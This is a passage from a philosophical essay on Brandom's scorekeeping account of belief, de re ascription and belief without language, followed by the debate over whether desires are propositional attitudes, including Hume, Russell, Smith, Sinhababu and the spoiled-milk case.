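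| Ann takes the swatch to the window, where both of them see that it is red. | Committed to "red" and "coloured", and entitled to both by what she sees. | Gives up "orange". Committed to "red" and "coloured", and now entitled to both by what he sees. |

Ann never said that the swatch was coloured, and she may not have thought it. Ben still includes that commitment in her score, because nothing can be red without being coloured. Having called the swatch red, she is also not entitled to call it green, whether or not she notices the conflict. If she then called it green all over, she would still be committed to her first claim, so Ben would have to record her as committed to both claims and entitled to neither.

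Ben's score may also include commitments that Ann would not recognise. Suppose he knows, but she does not, that this swatch is the sample for the hall curtains. Ben then counts Ann as committed to the claim that the sample for the hall curtains is red, although she does not include that commitment in her own score for herself.

### Which commitments explain behaviour

The difference between the two scores corresponds to an ambiguity in the word "believe". It can mean that people believe only what they take themselves to believe, or that they believe whatever their beliefs commit them to. Brandom gives the example of someone who believes that Kant revered the philosopher Johann Georg Hamann and that Hamann was the Magus of the North. In the second sense, she believes that Kant revered the Magus of the North, even if she has never considered the question. Because people switch between these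 senses, Brandom prefers to talk about commitments, and remarks that he doesn't "officially believe in beliefs". A person can acknowledge a commitment, or have it only because it follows from others she acknowledges.

Acknowledged commitments explain what people do. Suppose Ann wants the hall curtains to be any colour but red. If she doesn't know that this red swatch is the hall sample, she will leave it on the pile for the hall, even though she is committed to the hall sample's being red. She has that commitment only by consequence, so it gives Ben a reason to correct her but doesn't affect what she does. If he tells her that the swatch is the hall sample, she will probably acknowledge the commitment and take it off the pile.

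Brandom has two tests for whether someone acknowledges a commitment: being disposed to assert the claim, and using it as a premise in reasoning, including the reasoning behind one's actions. The tests usually agree. But a man may sincerely say that a ladder is safe and still refuse to climb it, though he badly wants his ball back from the roof. In a passage of *Making It Explicit* about the narrower sense of "believe", Brandom treats a person's sincere avowals as authoritative. But the premise the man acts on is a better guide to whether he will climb than what he says. Judged by that premise, acknowledged commitment is close to what other philosophers call belief, a state that combines with a desire to produce action. Brandom's replacement for belief therefore still needs something that plays this causal role.

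### The lawyer and the pathological liar

Ben can describe Ann's commitment in her terms or in his own. Brandom illustrates the choice with a trial. A prosecutor says that the defence attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The attorney objects that he believes the man who just testified is trustworthy, not that a pathological liar is. The prosecutor replies that he has shown this man to be a pathological liar. The lawyers disagree about the witness, not about whether liars can be trusted, but the prosecutor's wording makes the attorney sound absurd.

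A fairer prosecutor would say that the attorney believes *of* a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness. Philosophers call this a *de re* ascription (Latin for "about the thing"). A *de dicto* ascription ("about what is said") would be that the attorney believes *that* the man who just testified is a trustworthy witness. Brandom thinks the two forms specify the content of one belief in two ways, though many philosophers have thought that they report different kinds of belief. The believer would accept the words after "that" as expressing his commitment, while the prosecutor takes responsibility for the words after "of".

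Brandom states the rule in general terms. Suppose that, according to *A*, *B* acknowledges a commitment to F(*t*), where *t* is a term for some object and F says something about it. Suppose also that *A* accepts that *t* = *t′*. Then *A* may say

*B* believes of *t′* that F(it),

whether or not *B* would accept that *t* = *t′*. So Ben may say that Ann believes of the hall sample that it is red. He attributes to her the claim that it is red, and he himself undertakes the claim that the swatch is the hall sample.

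Scare quotes reverse this division of responsibility. Brandom imagines a politician who says that "patriotic freedom fighters" liberated a village. An opponent answers that those "patriotic freedom fighters" massacred its people. The opponent is responsible for the accusation but leaves the politician responsible for describing the fighters that way.

*De re* ascriptions also let people learn from someone whose other beliefs they don't share. In another of Brandom's examples, a shaman believes that drinking a liquor distilled from the bark of a certain tree prevents malaria. A listener may not know whether this is true. Once she knows that the liquor contains quinine, she can report that he believes of quinine that drinking it prevents malaria, and compare this with what else she knows about the drug.

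Brandom gives each form its own use in explaining action. When a hunter has mistaken a horse for a deer, his belief *that* the animal is a deer explains why he pulls the trigger. To predict what will happen, an observer should say that the hunter intends *of* the horse that he shoot it. That prediction is only as reliable as the observer's own belief that the animal is a horse.

### From perspectives to objects

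An inferentialist has to explain how claims come to be about things. Brandom answers that people use *de re* ascriptions to say what a belief is about. When Ben ascribes a belief to Ann in this way, he identifies what she is thinking about by substituting his own term for hers. His right to substitute depends on which inferences are good, so Brandom can describe what Ben does without first assuming a relation of reference between words and things.

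This explains what Ben is doing when he says what Ann's belief is about. It less clearly explains why her belief is about that swatch and not the one next to it, because Ben's own term must already pick out the right swatch. Brandom can answer that the content of "this swatch" depends partly on what Ann and Ben see, which his broad notion of inference allows. But then perception contributes at least as much as their difference in perspective to determining what her belief is about.

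Brandom treats truth in a similar way. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. When Ben counts Ann as knowing that the swatch is red, he attributes a commitment to her, counts her as entitled to it, and undertakes the same commitment himself. His own commitment takes the place of the requirement that her belief be true. When he calls her claim true, he endorses it rather than detecting a further property of it.

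Brandom insists that asking whether a speaker was entitled to an assertion differs from asking whether it is true, though his account may seem to leave Ben unable to distinguish what is true from what he accepts. In *Articulating Reasons* he uses incompatibility to explain how a claim's content can go beyond anyone's entitlement to it. If Ann is entitled to claim that the swatch is red, she is also entitled to claim that she is entitled to say so, and vice versa. But the claim that Ann has no evidence about the swatch's colour is incompatible only with her being entitled to call it red, and not with its being red. So the two claims have different contents, and when Ann calls the swatch red she isn't talking about her own entitlement.

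The same test distinguishes "The swatch is red" from "Everyone accepts that the swatch is red", so each scorekeeper can make sense of the possibility that everyone, including her, is wrong. She and everyone else must still judge from their own perspectives which claims are true. Brandom thus explains how people can have the idea of an objective fact even though no one has a neutral position from which to check the facts.

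### Bert's arthritis

In *Belief ascriptions and social externalism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2013), Loeffler tests this account against a famous thought experiment by the philosopher Tyler Burge. In the thought experiment, Bert has arthritis and knows a good deal about it, but he also believes that it has spread to his thighs. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he accepts the correction. Bert's duplicate, Twert, has the same bodily history and experiences, but doctors in his community use the word "arthritis" for an ailment that can also affect the thighs. Before they see their doctors, Bert has a false belief about arthritis, while Twert has a belief about a different ailment. Burge concludes that what people believe depends partly on how others in their community use words, a view called social externalism.

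This conclusion seems to raise a problem for belief-desire explanations. Bert and Twert are alike inside, and what goes on inside them seems enough to cause their behaviour. If so, the difference between their beliefs causes nothing.

Brandom's theory appears to solve this problem by allowing a belief report to capture both a content that depends on the community and a cause of the believer's behaviour. Take the report that Bert believes he has arthritis in his joints. On Brandom's view, the word "arthritis" in it expresses the shared concept, as Burge thinks. But a listener who knows Bert's story interprets the word according to the inferences Bert would draw, including his mistaken one about thighs, and Bert's readiness to draw those inferences is among the causes of what he does.

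Loeffler argues that people don't interpret such reports in this way. Philosophers who discuss Burge's example know about Bert's mistake, so if Brandom were right, they should immediately interpret the report in light of it and see little threat to psychological explanation. But almost all of them, including Burge's critics, give "arthritis" its ordinary meaning in the report. Brandom could reply that these philosophers are wrong about how they interpret the report. But he holds people responsible for the commitments they acknowledge and attribute, which is hard to justify unless they generally know what those commitments are. He could instead recommend his interpretation as an improvement on ordinary practice, but then it wouldn't explain how people with different beliefs already manage to communicate.

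Loeffler also doubts that the reports make differences in understanding explicit, even on Brandom's assumptions. Suppose a speaker who knows exactly what Arsky takes arthritis to be tells someone who has never met him, "Arsky believes that Bert has arthritis." The listener learns something about Arsky's opinion of Bert but nothing about how Arsky understands the word "arthritis." To convey that, the speaker would have to add, for example, that Arsky believes arthritis can affect the thighs, and the listener can learn from that addition even if he gives "arthritis" its ordinary meaning.

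These criticisms don't affect the courtroom example, because the lawyers disagree about whether a description fits the witness, not about what "liar" means. Brandom can keep his account of who is responsible for a description, but he has more trouble with people who understand the same word differently, which was the problem scorekeeping was supposed to solve. They may still keep track of such differences, as Ben could with Ann, but no one else can learn what they have recorded from a plain *de dicto* report.

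### Whether belief requires language

A dog or a baby asserts nothing, so it is hard to see how either could have a doxastic commitment. Brandom accepts this consequence and argues for it with a distinction between original and derivative intentionality. Intentionality is the feature of thoughts and words by which they are about something. A road sign has it derivatively, because it is about the road ahead only through the people who use and interpret it. Not all intentionality can be like this, since the interpreters' own thoughts must be about something too. Brandom's argument that original intentionality requires language has four steps:

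1. A state has propositional content only if it can serve as a premise and as a conclusion.
2. A premise is a reason for a conclusion, which a thinker can be right or wrong to draw. It is not enough that one state regularly causes another.
3. Being right or wrong in this way involves commitments and entitlements, which exist only where people treat one another as having them.
4. People can give reasons to one another only if they can make assertions, and a practice that includes assertions is a language.

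Original intentionality therefore belongs to communities of speakers, whose members interpret each other and need no interpreter from outside. Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls "Slab!" and an assistant who brings him a slab. Brandom denies that they have a genuine language, because neither can make a claim or give a reason for one.

Animals seem to be obvious counterexamples. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. The natural explanation is that the dog wants to catch the cat and believes it went up the oak, and people explain one another's behaviour in the same way. Some animals even seem to draw inferences. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus is said to have described a hunting dog that came to a place where three paths met, sniffed at two of them without finding a scent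 and ran down the third without sniffing. Infants raise a further problem, because a child with no beliefs about the things around her would struggle to work out what adults were saying about them, and so could hardly learn a language.

Brandom replies that animals and infants have beliefs only derivatively. An observer makes sense of the dog's barking by constructing reasoning that would justify it and treating the dog as if it had reasoned that way. The contents of the dog's beliefs come from the observer's language. Brandom accepts that animals are aware, but he calls their kind of awareness sentience and contrasts it with sapience, which involves responding to reasons. His account of *de re* ascription also lets an observer say the dog believes of the oak that the cat is up it, without crediting the dog with the concept of an oak. The difficulty is that the words after "that" should be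 ones the believer would acknowledge, and the dog would acknowledge none.

The reply describes how people talk about the dog, but it does not explain why such talk predicts the dog's behaviour so well. The dog would have barked up the same tree if nobody had been there to interpret it. Something in the dog must keep track of the cat when it is out of sight and guide the dog differently depending on the dog's goal. A parrot that squawks at red things does much less than this. If acknowledged commitments explain human actions because of what they cause, an animal's state with a similar causal role can fairly be called a belief in the same explanatory sense.

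The argument depends on its second step, that only a reason can be a premise. Anyone who accepts this step will find the conclusion hard to avoid, but someone who thinks that a state can represent the cat's position because of how it guides the dog, and because it can be wrong about that position, need not accept it. Brandom's case is much stronger when applied to responsibility. Nobody can ask the dog to justify its barking, and a baby takes on commitments only as she learns to answer for what she says. Adults may help her by treating her first words as claims before she can defend them, but she must already be able to notice and remember things to benefit.

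### Whether commitment is a normative notion

Brandom's argument about animals assumes that belief is a matter of norms. In *Making It Explicit* he says commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this can't be right. An obligation to do something implies permission to do it, yet Ann can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as she would be if she called the swatch both red and green. So either a commitment need not bring an obligation, or a permission need not bring an entitlement. The comparison with permission is also doubtful because entitlement to a claim seems to require a reason for it, and people often have permission to do things they have no reason to do.

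Brandom also suggests defining a commitment to do something as a lack of entitlement not to do it. Laurier objects that someone with two incompatible commitments could then be entitled to neither, although Brandom allows that she may keep her entitlement to one. This objection is weaker, because Brandom's definition of incompatibility already has that result, and he accepts it for the microbiologist whose two conclusions about a sample conflict.

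Laurier's more serious doubt is whether commitment is normative at all. In the inference "The sky is red, therefore it is not blue," Brandom's account makes anyone committed to the premise automatically committed to the conclusion. Nobody can break this connection the way they can break a norm. But a person can acknowledge that the sky is red and refuse to acknowledge that it isn't blue, which would be irrational, so the norm applies to what she acknowledges. Her reason for the conclusion is that the sky is red, not that she is committed to that claim. If being committed to a claim were itself a reason to endorse what follows from it, people could justify their claims just by making them.

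Laurier also finds an ambiguity in entitlement. If a match is dry, that is a reason to think it will light if someone strikes it. If it is also very cold, that is a reason to think it won't. Someone who knows both facts has some entitlement to say that it will light, but she is not entitled to say so all things considered. Laurier thinks that the inferences Brandom describes as preserving commitment are really those that preserve entitlement all things considered. If so, Brandom's theory would not need preservation of commitment as a separate relation.

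The score table suggests that it does. Suppose Ann fails to defend her claim that the swatch is red but refuses to withdraw it. She then has no entitlement to carry over to the claim that the swatch is coloured. She still has to answer for that claim, though, and Ben can attack her original one by showing that the swatch has no colour. An account that mentions only entitlement would cover what Ann would be entitled to if she were entitled to "red", but not what she has to answer for now.

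Brandom can also give up the comparison with obligation without losing much, because commitments can matter to what people ought to do even if no norm connects one commitment to another. A chess player whose king is in checkmate has lost whatever she does next, but she would break the rules if she kept moving her pieces. Similarly, Ann's commitment to "red" commits her to "coloured" whatever she does, but she ought to defend or withdraw her claim when someone challenges it.

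Laurier proposes starting with norms about acknowledging claims and explaining inference in terms of them. This raises a problem for Brandom, because acknowledging a claim is already an intentional act, and he hoped to explain such acts in terms of commitments. He can reply that people acknowledge and attribute commitments in practice, by how they treat each other, before they can put them into words. But he then has to describe that treatment without assuming that their acts already have content, and his appeal to sanctions has not yet done this. Laurier's change of emphasis does not weaken the explanation of action, since Ann acts on what she acknowledges when she leaves the red swatch on the pile for the hall.

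## Whether desires are attitudes towards propositions

When Ann takes the red swatch off the pile for the hall, she acts on what she has just learned about it and on her wish that the hall curtains not be red. Brandom's account of commitment covers her belief about the swatch. Her wish can combine with that belief only if it also has the right kind of content, and some philosophers deny that desires have propositions as their contents.

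### Hume's "original existence"

On an influential reading, given by Anthony Kenny in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), David Hume denied that desires have propositional objects. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume counts desires among the passions, and he calls a passion "an original existence" that "contains not any representative quality", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything. He says that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty, sick or over five feet tall does. A man's height isn't about anything, and if a desire is like a height, it isn't a desire *that* anything be so.

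Platts (1994), in *Deseos distinguidos* ("Distinguished Desires"), replies that everything depends on what Hume meant by a copy. In the next sentence of the *Treatise*, Hume concludes that a passion cannot conflict with truth or reason, because such a conflict is a disagreement between an idea, considered as a copy, and the thing it represents. Later in the book he says that passions, volitions and actions can neither agree nor disagree with the facts. Hume is therefore concluding that desires are not true or false, which is compatible with their having objects.

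Platts reads Hume as holding that the object of a desire is a proposition, but that the desire aims to change things rather than record them. On this reading, Hume was describing the direction of fit that separates desires from beliefs. Platts adds that Hume confused this with the idea that desires are forces that push people to act, an idea Platts rejects.

Thirst is an awkward example for Kenny because a thirsty man wants something to drink, so Hume can hardly have meant to list only states that have no object. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume says that the object of pride is oneself and the object of love is another person. But a person is not a proposition, and being over five feet tall, which Hume also lists, has no object at all. The text supports Platts's view that passions can be about something, but leaves unclear whether they are about propositions. Platts concedes that Hume was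 careless about the difference between a proposition and its parts.

Kenny and Platts agree that Hume cut desire off from reasoning, but they explain it differently. On Kenny's reading, a desire has no proposition as its object, so the question whether it is reasonable cannot arise. On Platts's reading, the question could arise, but Hume has no coherent idea of how one state could give rise to another by being a reason for it. He therefore cannot make sense of any reasoning as something that happens in the natural world. A philosopher who accepts that desires have propositional contents therefore still has to explain how reasoning can change them.

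### Reports of desires and the desires themselves

Platts distinguishes the claim that any report of a desire can take the form "*A* wants that *p*", with a complete sentence in place of *p*, from the claim that desires are propositional attitudes. He says that, roughly speaking, the truth of the first claim is necessary but not sufficient for the truth of the second.

Being able to rephrase "wants to" as "wants that" isn't enough to show that desires are attitudes towards propositions. A sunflower has no attitudes, but people say that it wants to face the sun, and anyone who accepts this can also accept the clumsier sentence "The sunflower wants that it face the sun".

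The claim about reports is less obvious than it looks. Anscombe imagined a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud, and asked what he could find desirable about it. The usual rewriting is that he wants to have a saucer of mud. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, asks whether this means that he wants someone to give him one, wants to own one, or wants one to be at his free disposal. The man's words do not settle this, and Platts thinks that is partly why the man's desire is so puzzling.

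Another example comes from Quine, who pointed out in 1956 that "I want a sloop" has two readings. The speaker may have a particular boat in mind, or he may only want relief from slooplessness. Platts rewrites the second reading as Quine's wanting that he be free of his slooplessness, and describes cases that this formula doesn't fit. Quine might already own one sloop and want another. He might have no existing sloop in mind but not be satisfied with just any sloop. Or he might desire love, like Prufrock, the speaker of T. S. Eliot's poem. In *Moral Realities*, Platts (1991) sets the sloop and the desire for love aside by considering only what people want to *do*, though he says that a full theory of desire would have to deal with them.

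Some of these cases only need a better sentence. The owner who wants another sloop wants it to be the case that he has one more than he has now. Love is harder, because Prufrock may want someone to love him, or want to love someone, or both, and he may not have asked himself which. The hardest case is the man who wants a sloop, but not just any sloop. He may be unable to say what would satisfy him, although he can tell whether a particular sloop would do when he is offered it. No one, including him, could then replace "He wants a sloop" with an accurate sentence of the form "He wants that *p*". But his desire still divides the possible outcomes into those that would satisfy it and those that wouldn't, which is what a proposition does. So the claim about reports could be false in his case while the claim about desires was true, which makes Platts's rough statement of how the two claims are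 related a little too strong.

### Russell's birds

Platts thinks Russell poses a more serious challenge in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). According to Russell, the ordinary view is that "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" express two attitudes to the same content. He thinks this view is almost completely wrong.

One of Russell's reasons is that people often act on desires they are unaware of. In his example, someone who hates a man has an impulse to hurt him, and so comes to believe that the man is wicked and that punishment will reform him. Russell thought this explained why the criminal law has always been harsher than a real wish to reform criminals would make it. Platts thinks the ordinary view may survive this example, since the object of an unconscious desire could be the proposition that the person would have in mind if the desire became conscious.

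Russell's other reason is harder to answer. Birds mate, build a nest, lay eggs in it, sit on them and feed the young. A bird doing this for the first time cannot have foreseen the result, so Russell concludes that some impulse drives each step, not the prospect of the result. He calls the whole series a behaviour cycle. It begins with a mental event that involves discomfort and continues, unless interrupted, until the animal reaches a state in which it is quiet. That final state of affairs is the *purpose* of the cycle, and the initial mental event is the *desire*. The bird need have no idea of the purpose. Human beings differ only in having beliefs about what would end their restlessness, and these beliefs are often false. A boy thinks that a girlfriend would end his restlessness, gets one, and finds that he was wrong. He has to work out what his own behaviour is for, much as an ornithologist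 does with a bird's.

On this theory, reports of the form "*A* wants that *p*" could be acceptable, with *p* describing the purpose of the cycle, even though the desire itself does not have *p* as its content. People also think about their desires, but Platts thinks it is far from clear that this is a problem for the theory, since the concepts they use could all belong to their beliefs.

Platts's objection concerns practical deliberation. On Russell's theory, the man who wants to know the time is restless, and he may believe that knowing the time would end his restlessness and that looking at his watch would tell him the time. These beliefs give him a reason to look only if he also wants his restlessness to end. But that desire would have a content, and the theory has no such desires. On this theory, then, he never looks at his watch intentionally, or even thinks about his desires intentionally.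 Russell might accept this, because he defines voluntary movements by the part the higher nerve centres play in them and avoids the notion of intentional action. Platts cautiously concludes that it would be easier to join Russell in denying that desires are propositional attitudes if there were an argument that intentional action is impossible.

A follower of Russell could reply that the man needs no second desire, because his discomfort and his beliefs are enough to make him look. But then the discomfort and the belief about what would end it together play the role that a desire with the content "I know the time" was supposed to play. The follower can keep Russell's description of the discomfort and the belief, but must accept that the two together have a propositional content.

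Another example from *Moral Realities* gives some positive evidence for such contents. The philosopher Richard Taylor had imagined the gods injecting Sisyphus with a substance that made him want to roll stones. Platts contrasts this Sisyphus, who has only an urge, with one who rolls stones to placate the gods. In Hansberg's (1993) retelling in *Moral y deseo*, the second Sisyphus would probably stop if he came to believe that the gods were dead. If he thought something else would placate them, he might try that, and if he were exhausted he might arrange for his wrist to break "accidentally". These responses have little in common as movements, but they make sense together because each depends on what he believes about placating the gods and the burden of doing so. The first Sisyphus's urge has no such connection with his beliefs about the gods.

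Both arguments apply to creatures that work out what to do, and a nesting bird may not be one, so neither argument counts against Russell's account of the bird.

### Smith's case against feelings

Russell holds that every desire begins with discomfort. Platts answers that people intentionally cross streets, open newspapers and shut doors without any discomfort prompting them. They tend to feel a desire when something obstructs it. He also denies that the desirer must have an image of the future. When a man crosses the street, the cause is a present state of his, the desire that he cross it, and a full specification of that state must include its content.

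Smith argues against the view that a desire is a feeling in the way that a pain is, as part of his defence of what he calls the Humean theory of motivation. On this theory, a person who acts for a reason must have both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Holton observes in his lecture notes, *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, that the theory has grown from the thought that a belief alone cannot move anyone to the stronger claim that a desire is always necessary. The stronger claim is hard to believe if desires are feelings, as Platts had pointed out in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). He considered people who do what they think right without apparently wanting to, and wrote that insisting they must desire it is either false to their experience or empty. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Smith rejects the assumption that a claim about someone's desires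 must be a claim about her experience, and he argues the point again in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

Smith first argues that people can have desires without feeling them. A father who wants his children to do well may feel this desire only now and then, perhaps when he thinks about how vulnerable they are, but he still has it when he is busy with something else. A pain, by contrast, ends when he stops feeling it. Hume had already allowed for unfelt desires by describing "calm" passions, which people know more by their effects than by any feeling.

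Smith's next premise is that people can be wrong about what they want. Each day John goes out of his way to buy his newspaper at a particular stand, though stands on his direct route sell the same paper at the same price. The only difference is that his favourite stand has mirrors behind the counter, so he can't help seeing himself. John sincerely denies that he goes there to look at his reflection, but if someone took the mirrors away, he would no longer prefer the stand. Smith also describes the opposite error. A man professes that he wants above all to be a great musician, as his mother has always hoped he would be. When she dies, he loses interest in music. It seems his real desire was to avoid disappointing her.

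If desires were sensations, and people always knew what sensations they were having, neither mistake would be possible. The newspaper case leaves some room for doubt. The mirrors affect where John shops, but they might attract him because they make the stand brighter, rather than because they show him his face. To decide, one would have to know whether he lingers at shop windows, or whether a well-lit stand without mirrors would attract him as much. But that evidence is about what John does and would do, and Smith's argument requires only that introspection doesn't settle the question.

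Not every denial of a desire is a mistake of this kind. Someone may say she doesn't want to go to work when she means only that she gets no pleasure from it. According to *How verbal reports of desire may mislead*, she would admit if pressed that she wants to go in order to pay the rent. John, by contrast, would go on denying his desire no matter how carefully someone explained the question.

The remaining premise is that desires have propositional contents and sensations do not. A person can desire that her children do well, but nobody has a headache that anything is so. If a desire were only a sensation, nothing would make it a desire for one thing and not another. The premise begs the question against anyone who denies that desires have propositional contents, such as Hume on Kenny's reading, who compares a passion with a man's height. But it is effective against philosophers who hold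 both that desires are sensations and that they combine with beliefs to explain action.

Someone who thinks desires are feelings can fall back on the view that a desire is a feeling together with a content. Smith replies that the father's unfelt desire is a counterexample to this view too, and that the feeling does not help explain the content. He explains desires by what they dispose people to do. Platts leaves more room for feelings. Hansberg reports that Platts sorts desires into four kinds and holds that one of them, which includes hunger and the other appetites, does have an essential feel. She doubts that even this division is quite right. The general desire not to suffer seems to belong with the appetites, because nobody needs a further reason for it, but someone who is comfortable can have it without feeling anything.

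### Wanting a thing

Smith and Platts both assume that whatever a person wants can be put as a proposition. In everyday English, though, people mostly say that they want a beer, a bicycle or another person. Talbot Brewer, in *Three Dogmas of Desire* (2006), takes this way of speaking at face value. He mentions desiring a Harley-Davidson and desiring the fields of one's youth, and doubts that all such desires can be translated into desires that something be the case. Desires directed at a thing or person rather than a proposition are called objectual. In *Against Propositionalism* (2007), Michelle Montague argues against the wider claim that *every* attitude has a propositional object. She accepts the claim for belief and does not directly attack it for desire. But she thinks that all desires depend on a more basic attitude, liking, and that what people like is often just a thing, such as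 chocolate, a smell or a painting.

Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, defends the propositional view. Suppose that Jenny and Charles both desire the actor Johnny Depp, but Jenny wants to make love to him and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If the object of each desire is simply Depp, they desire the same thing, which Sinhababu thinks would be a bizarre thing to say. An objectualist could answer that they desire him for different reasons. But the difference in their reasons must come from a difference in their minds, and the obvious one is that Jenny wants it to be the case that she makes love to him and Charles wants it to be the case that he eats him.

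Sinhababu's other argument is about explanation. Jenny desires chocolate and a diamond necklace. She will eat the chocolate and wear the necklace, and has no inclination to do the reverse, but nobody could work that out from a list of the objects she desires. A dog called Rover, who desires both the meat and Lassie, raises the same problem. On Sinhababu's view, "Jenny desires chocolate" is shorthand that leaves out the relation, in this case eating. Speakers state the relation only when their listeners can't supply it. He admits that he has no formula for expanding the shorthand, because the right expansion depends on facts about the desirer.

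An objectualist could move the missing relation into the attitude. Jenny would then have the attitude of desiring-to-eat towards chocolate and desiring-to-wear towards the necklace. Sinhababu objects that there would be as many attitudes as there are things to do with objects, and that it would be unclear why desiring-to-eat and desiring-to-wear have so much in common. Both move people to act, make it pleasant to imagine success, and draw attention to their objects, as one would expect if both are desires. The propositional view also needs no new kind of entity, because everyone in this debate already uses propositions, or something much like them, to describe beliefs.

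These are good arguments against taking a bare object as the whole content of a desire, but they are less decisive in favour of propositions. The infinitive "to eat chocolate" also specifies what Jenny would do with the chocolate, and it isn't a complete sentence. Brewer treats desires *to do* something as a separate group that resists translation into "that" clauses. If he wants to go fishing, he may be drawn by the trout, the mountains or wading in a cool stream, and "that he go fishing" leaves this out. Sinhababu replies that "to go fishing" leaves it out too. Either view can supply the missing part by adding a further desire, such as the desire to catch a trout. Sinhababu's own version of the propositional view also allows states of affairs as contents, along with the properties that David Lewis thought people ascribe to themselves. A complete proposition has an advantage over an infinitive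 because people want many things that are not for them to do. The father wants his children to do well, and a farmer wants it to rain. Their desires combine with beliefs just as Jenny's do, so it is simpler to give them all the same kind of content.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects on psychological rather than linguistic grounds. He says a laboratory rat desires food, not that it should have food. Most mammals cannot recognise themselves in a mirror, and he doubts that they can represent abstract relations, so a desire *that I eat this* seems to be beyond them. Human hunger probably works much the same way. Sinhababu replies that an animal's desire can have this content even if the animal has no such thought. Whatever makes a dog try to eat a piece of meat, rather than mate with it, is part of what makes its desire a desire that it eat the meat.

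Sinhababu's standard for having a propositional content is low enough that Russell's nesting birds meet it. As Platts observes, Russell's argument rules out theories on which the content of a desire depends on the animal's own idea of what it wants, and Sinhababu doesn't hold such a theory. But the low standard weakens the claim that desires are propositional attitudes. For Rover, the claim means that his behaviour is organised around an outcome, while for a person who deliberates, it also means that she can think of the outcome and reason about how to bring it about. The story of the watch depends on this stronger claim. Thagard's evidence counts against the stronger claim for rats, but it gives no reason to doubt it for people making plans.

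Montague's examples count less against the thesis about desire. Even if liking chocolate is not an attitude towards a proposition, it could give rise to a desire that is, namely the desire that one eat some. It is also doubtful that every desire depends on a liking, since a smoker who no longer likes cigarettes can still want one. Sinhababu thinks that liking is propositional too. In his example, Tim likes the taste of chocolate and Lou likes looking at its smooth brown surface, and Sinhababu finds it wrong to say that they like the same thing. He proposes that to like something is to take pleasure in perceiving or imagining that it is so. This account fits liking to ride a motorcycle better than it fits liking a person.

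He analyses missing Athens as believing that one has left it and having an unsatisfied desire to be there. He offers no analysis of love, saying only that a lover has many propositional desires, such as that the beloved be happy, and that nobody has shown that love involves anything else that explains how lovers think and act. This gives both sides a reason for patience, but it does not yet answer the example in *Deseos distinguidos* of a boy who tells his girlfriend that she is all he wants.

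### Spoiled milk

A debated example about milk resembles the case of the man who would not be satisfied with just any sloop. Suppose that Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie, says that she wants to drink some milk but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She could drink it, but she doesn't. She has reported a desire that she drink milk. If she drank the spoiled milk, it would be true that she drank milk, but it seems wrong to say that her desire would be satisfied.

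Many philosophers have accepted a principle that rules this out:

If a person wants *p*, she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the circumstances in which *p* is true.

Delia Graff Fara and William Lycan rejected such principles because of cases like Millie's, relying on intuitions about when people get what they want. David Braun and Jesse Prinz don't share those intuitions. They distinguish satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it, so they can say that the spoiled milk would satisfy Millie's desire but leave *her* dissatisfied. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, try to get past this disagreement by looking at what Millie is disposed to do.

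They start from the idea that people are disposed to satisfy their desires. More precisely, if someone has a desire that is satisfied exactly when *p* is true, she is disposed to do what she believes will bring *p* about. Millie wants to drink milk, and she believes that drinking the spoiled milk would bring it about that she drinks milk, but she is not disposed to drink it. So she does not have a desire that any drink of milk would satisfy. She has a desire that is satisfied in fewer circumstances, perhaps only those in which she drinks *fresh* milk.

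An opponent might argue that Millie says something false but useful when she says she wants to drink milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside the Paris city limits and tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take this back if pressed. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and has nothing to take back when someone points this out. Millie is like Yannick, because she can agree that she wants fresh milk without withdrawing her claim to want milk.

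Another way out is to say that Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but doesn't because she has a stronger desire not to be sick. Such conflicts do happen. Portia wants to buy a Porsche and doesn't, because it would ruin her. But Portia sees something attractive in buying the car, whereas the milk in Millie's refrigerator has none of the qualities she enjoys in milk.

Grant and Phillips-Brown use the case of Trina to answer anyone who still suspects a hidden conflict. Her neighbour has put up a full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David* in view of her kitchen window, and she wants to have a tree planted in her backyard by the end of the day to block the view. The only trees available are bonsais, so she does nothing. She wouldn't mind either way if someone offered to plant a bonsai for her. She has no aversion that could be holding back a disposition to have one planted.

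Braun and Prinz could object that people are disposed to make themselves feel satisfied, not to satisfy each of their desires. But a person may work to make her name live on after her death, knowing that she will feel nothing then and that the work itself gives her no satisfaction. She is disposed to bring about what she wants even though doing so won't make her feel satisfied.

The argument must distinguish cases like Trina's from cases like Portia's, or it would prove too much. Millie is presumably not disposed to steal fresh milk from a child, but it would be odd to conclude that she wants fresh milk that she hasn't stolen. The natural explanation is that stolen milk would give her what she wants, but she also wants not to steal. A reasonable test is whether the outcome keeps anything that attracted the person. This test gives clear results for the spoiled milk and the bonsai, but less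 clear ones for milk that is only slightly sour.

Grant and Phillips-Brown say that their argument has no bearing on whether desire is a propositional attitude. It works equally well if Millie's desire is simply *to drink milk*, since drinking spoiled milk is a way of doing that. What it puts in doubt is the path from a report to a satisfaction condition, which has three steps:

- If "Millie wants to drink milk" is true, Millie stands in the relation of wanting to the proposition that she drinks milk.
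- If she stands in that relation to the proposition, she has a desire with that proposition as its content.
- If she has a desire with that content, it is satisfied in exactly the circumstances in which the proposition is true.

At least one of these steps must fail, and Grant and Phillips-Brown leave open which. If the faulty step is the one from wanting to content, they suggest replacing it with the claim that a person who wants *p* has a desire whose content is some proposition *q* that entails *p*. Millie wants to drink milk because she has a desire that she drink fresh milk, and she can't drink fresh milk without drinking milk. But it doesn't follow that a person who has a desire whose content entails *p* wants *p*. A patient may want to die quickly without wanting to die, although dying quickly entails dying.

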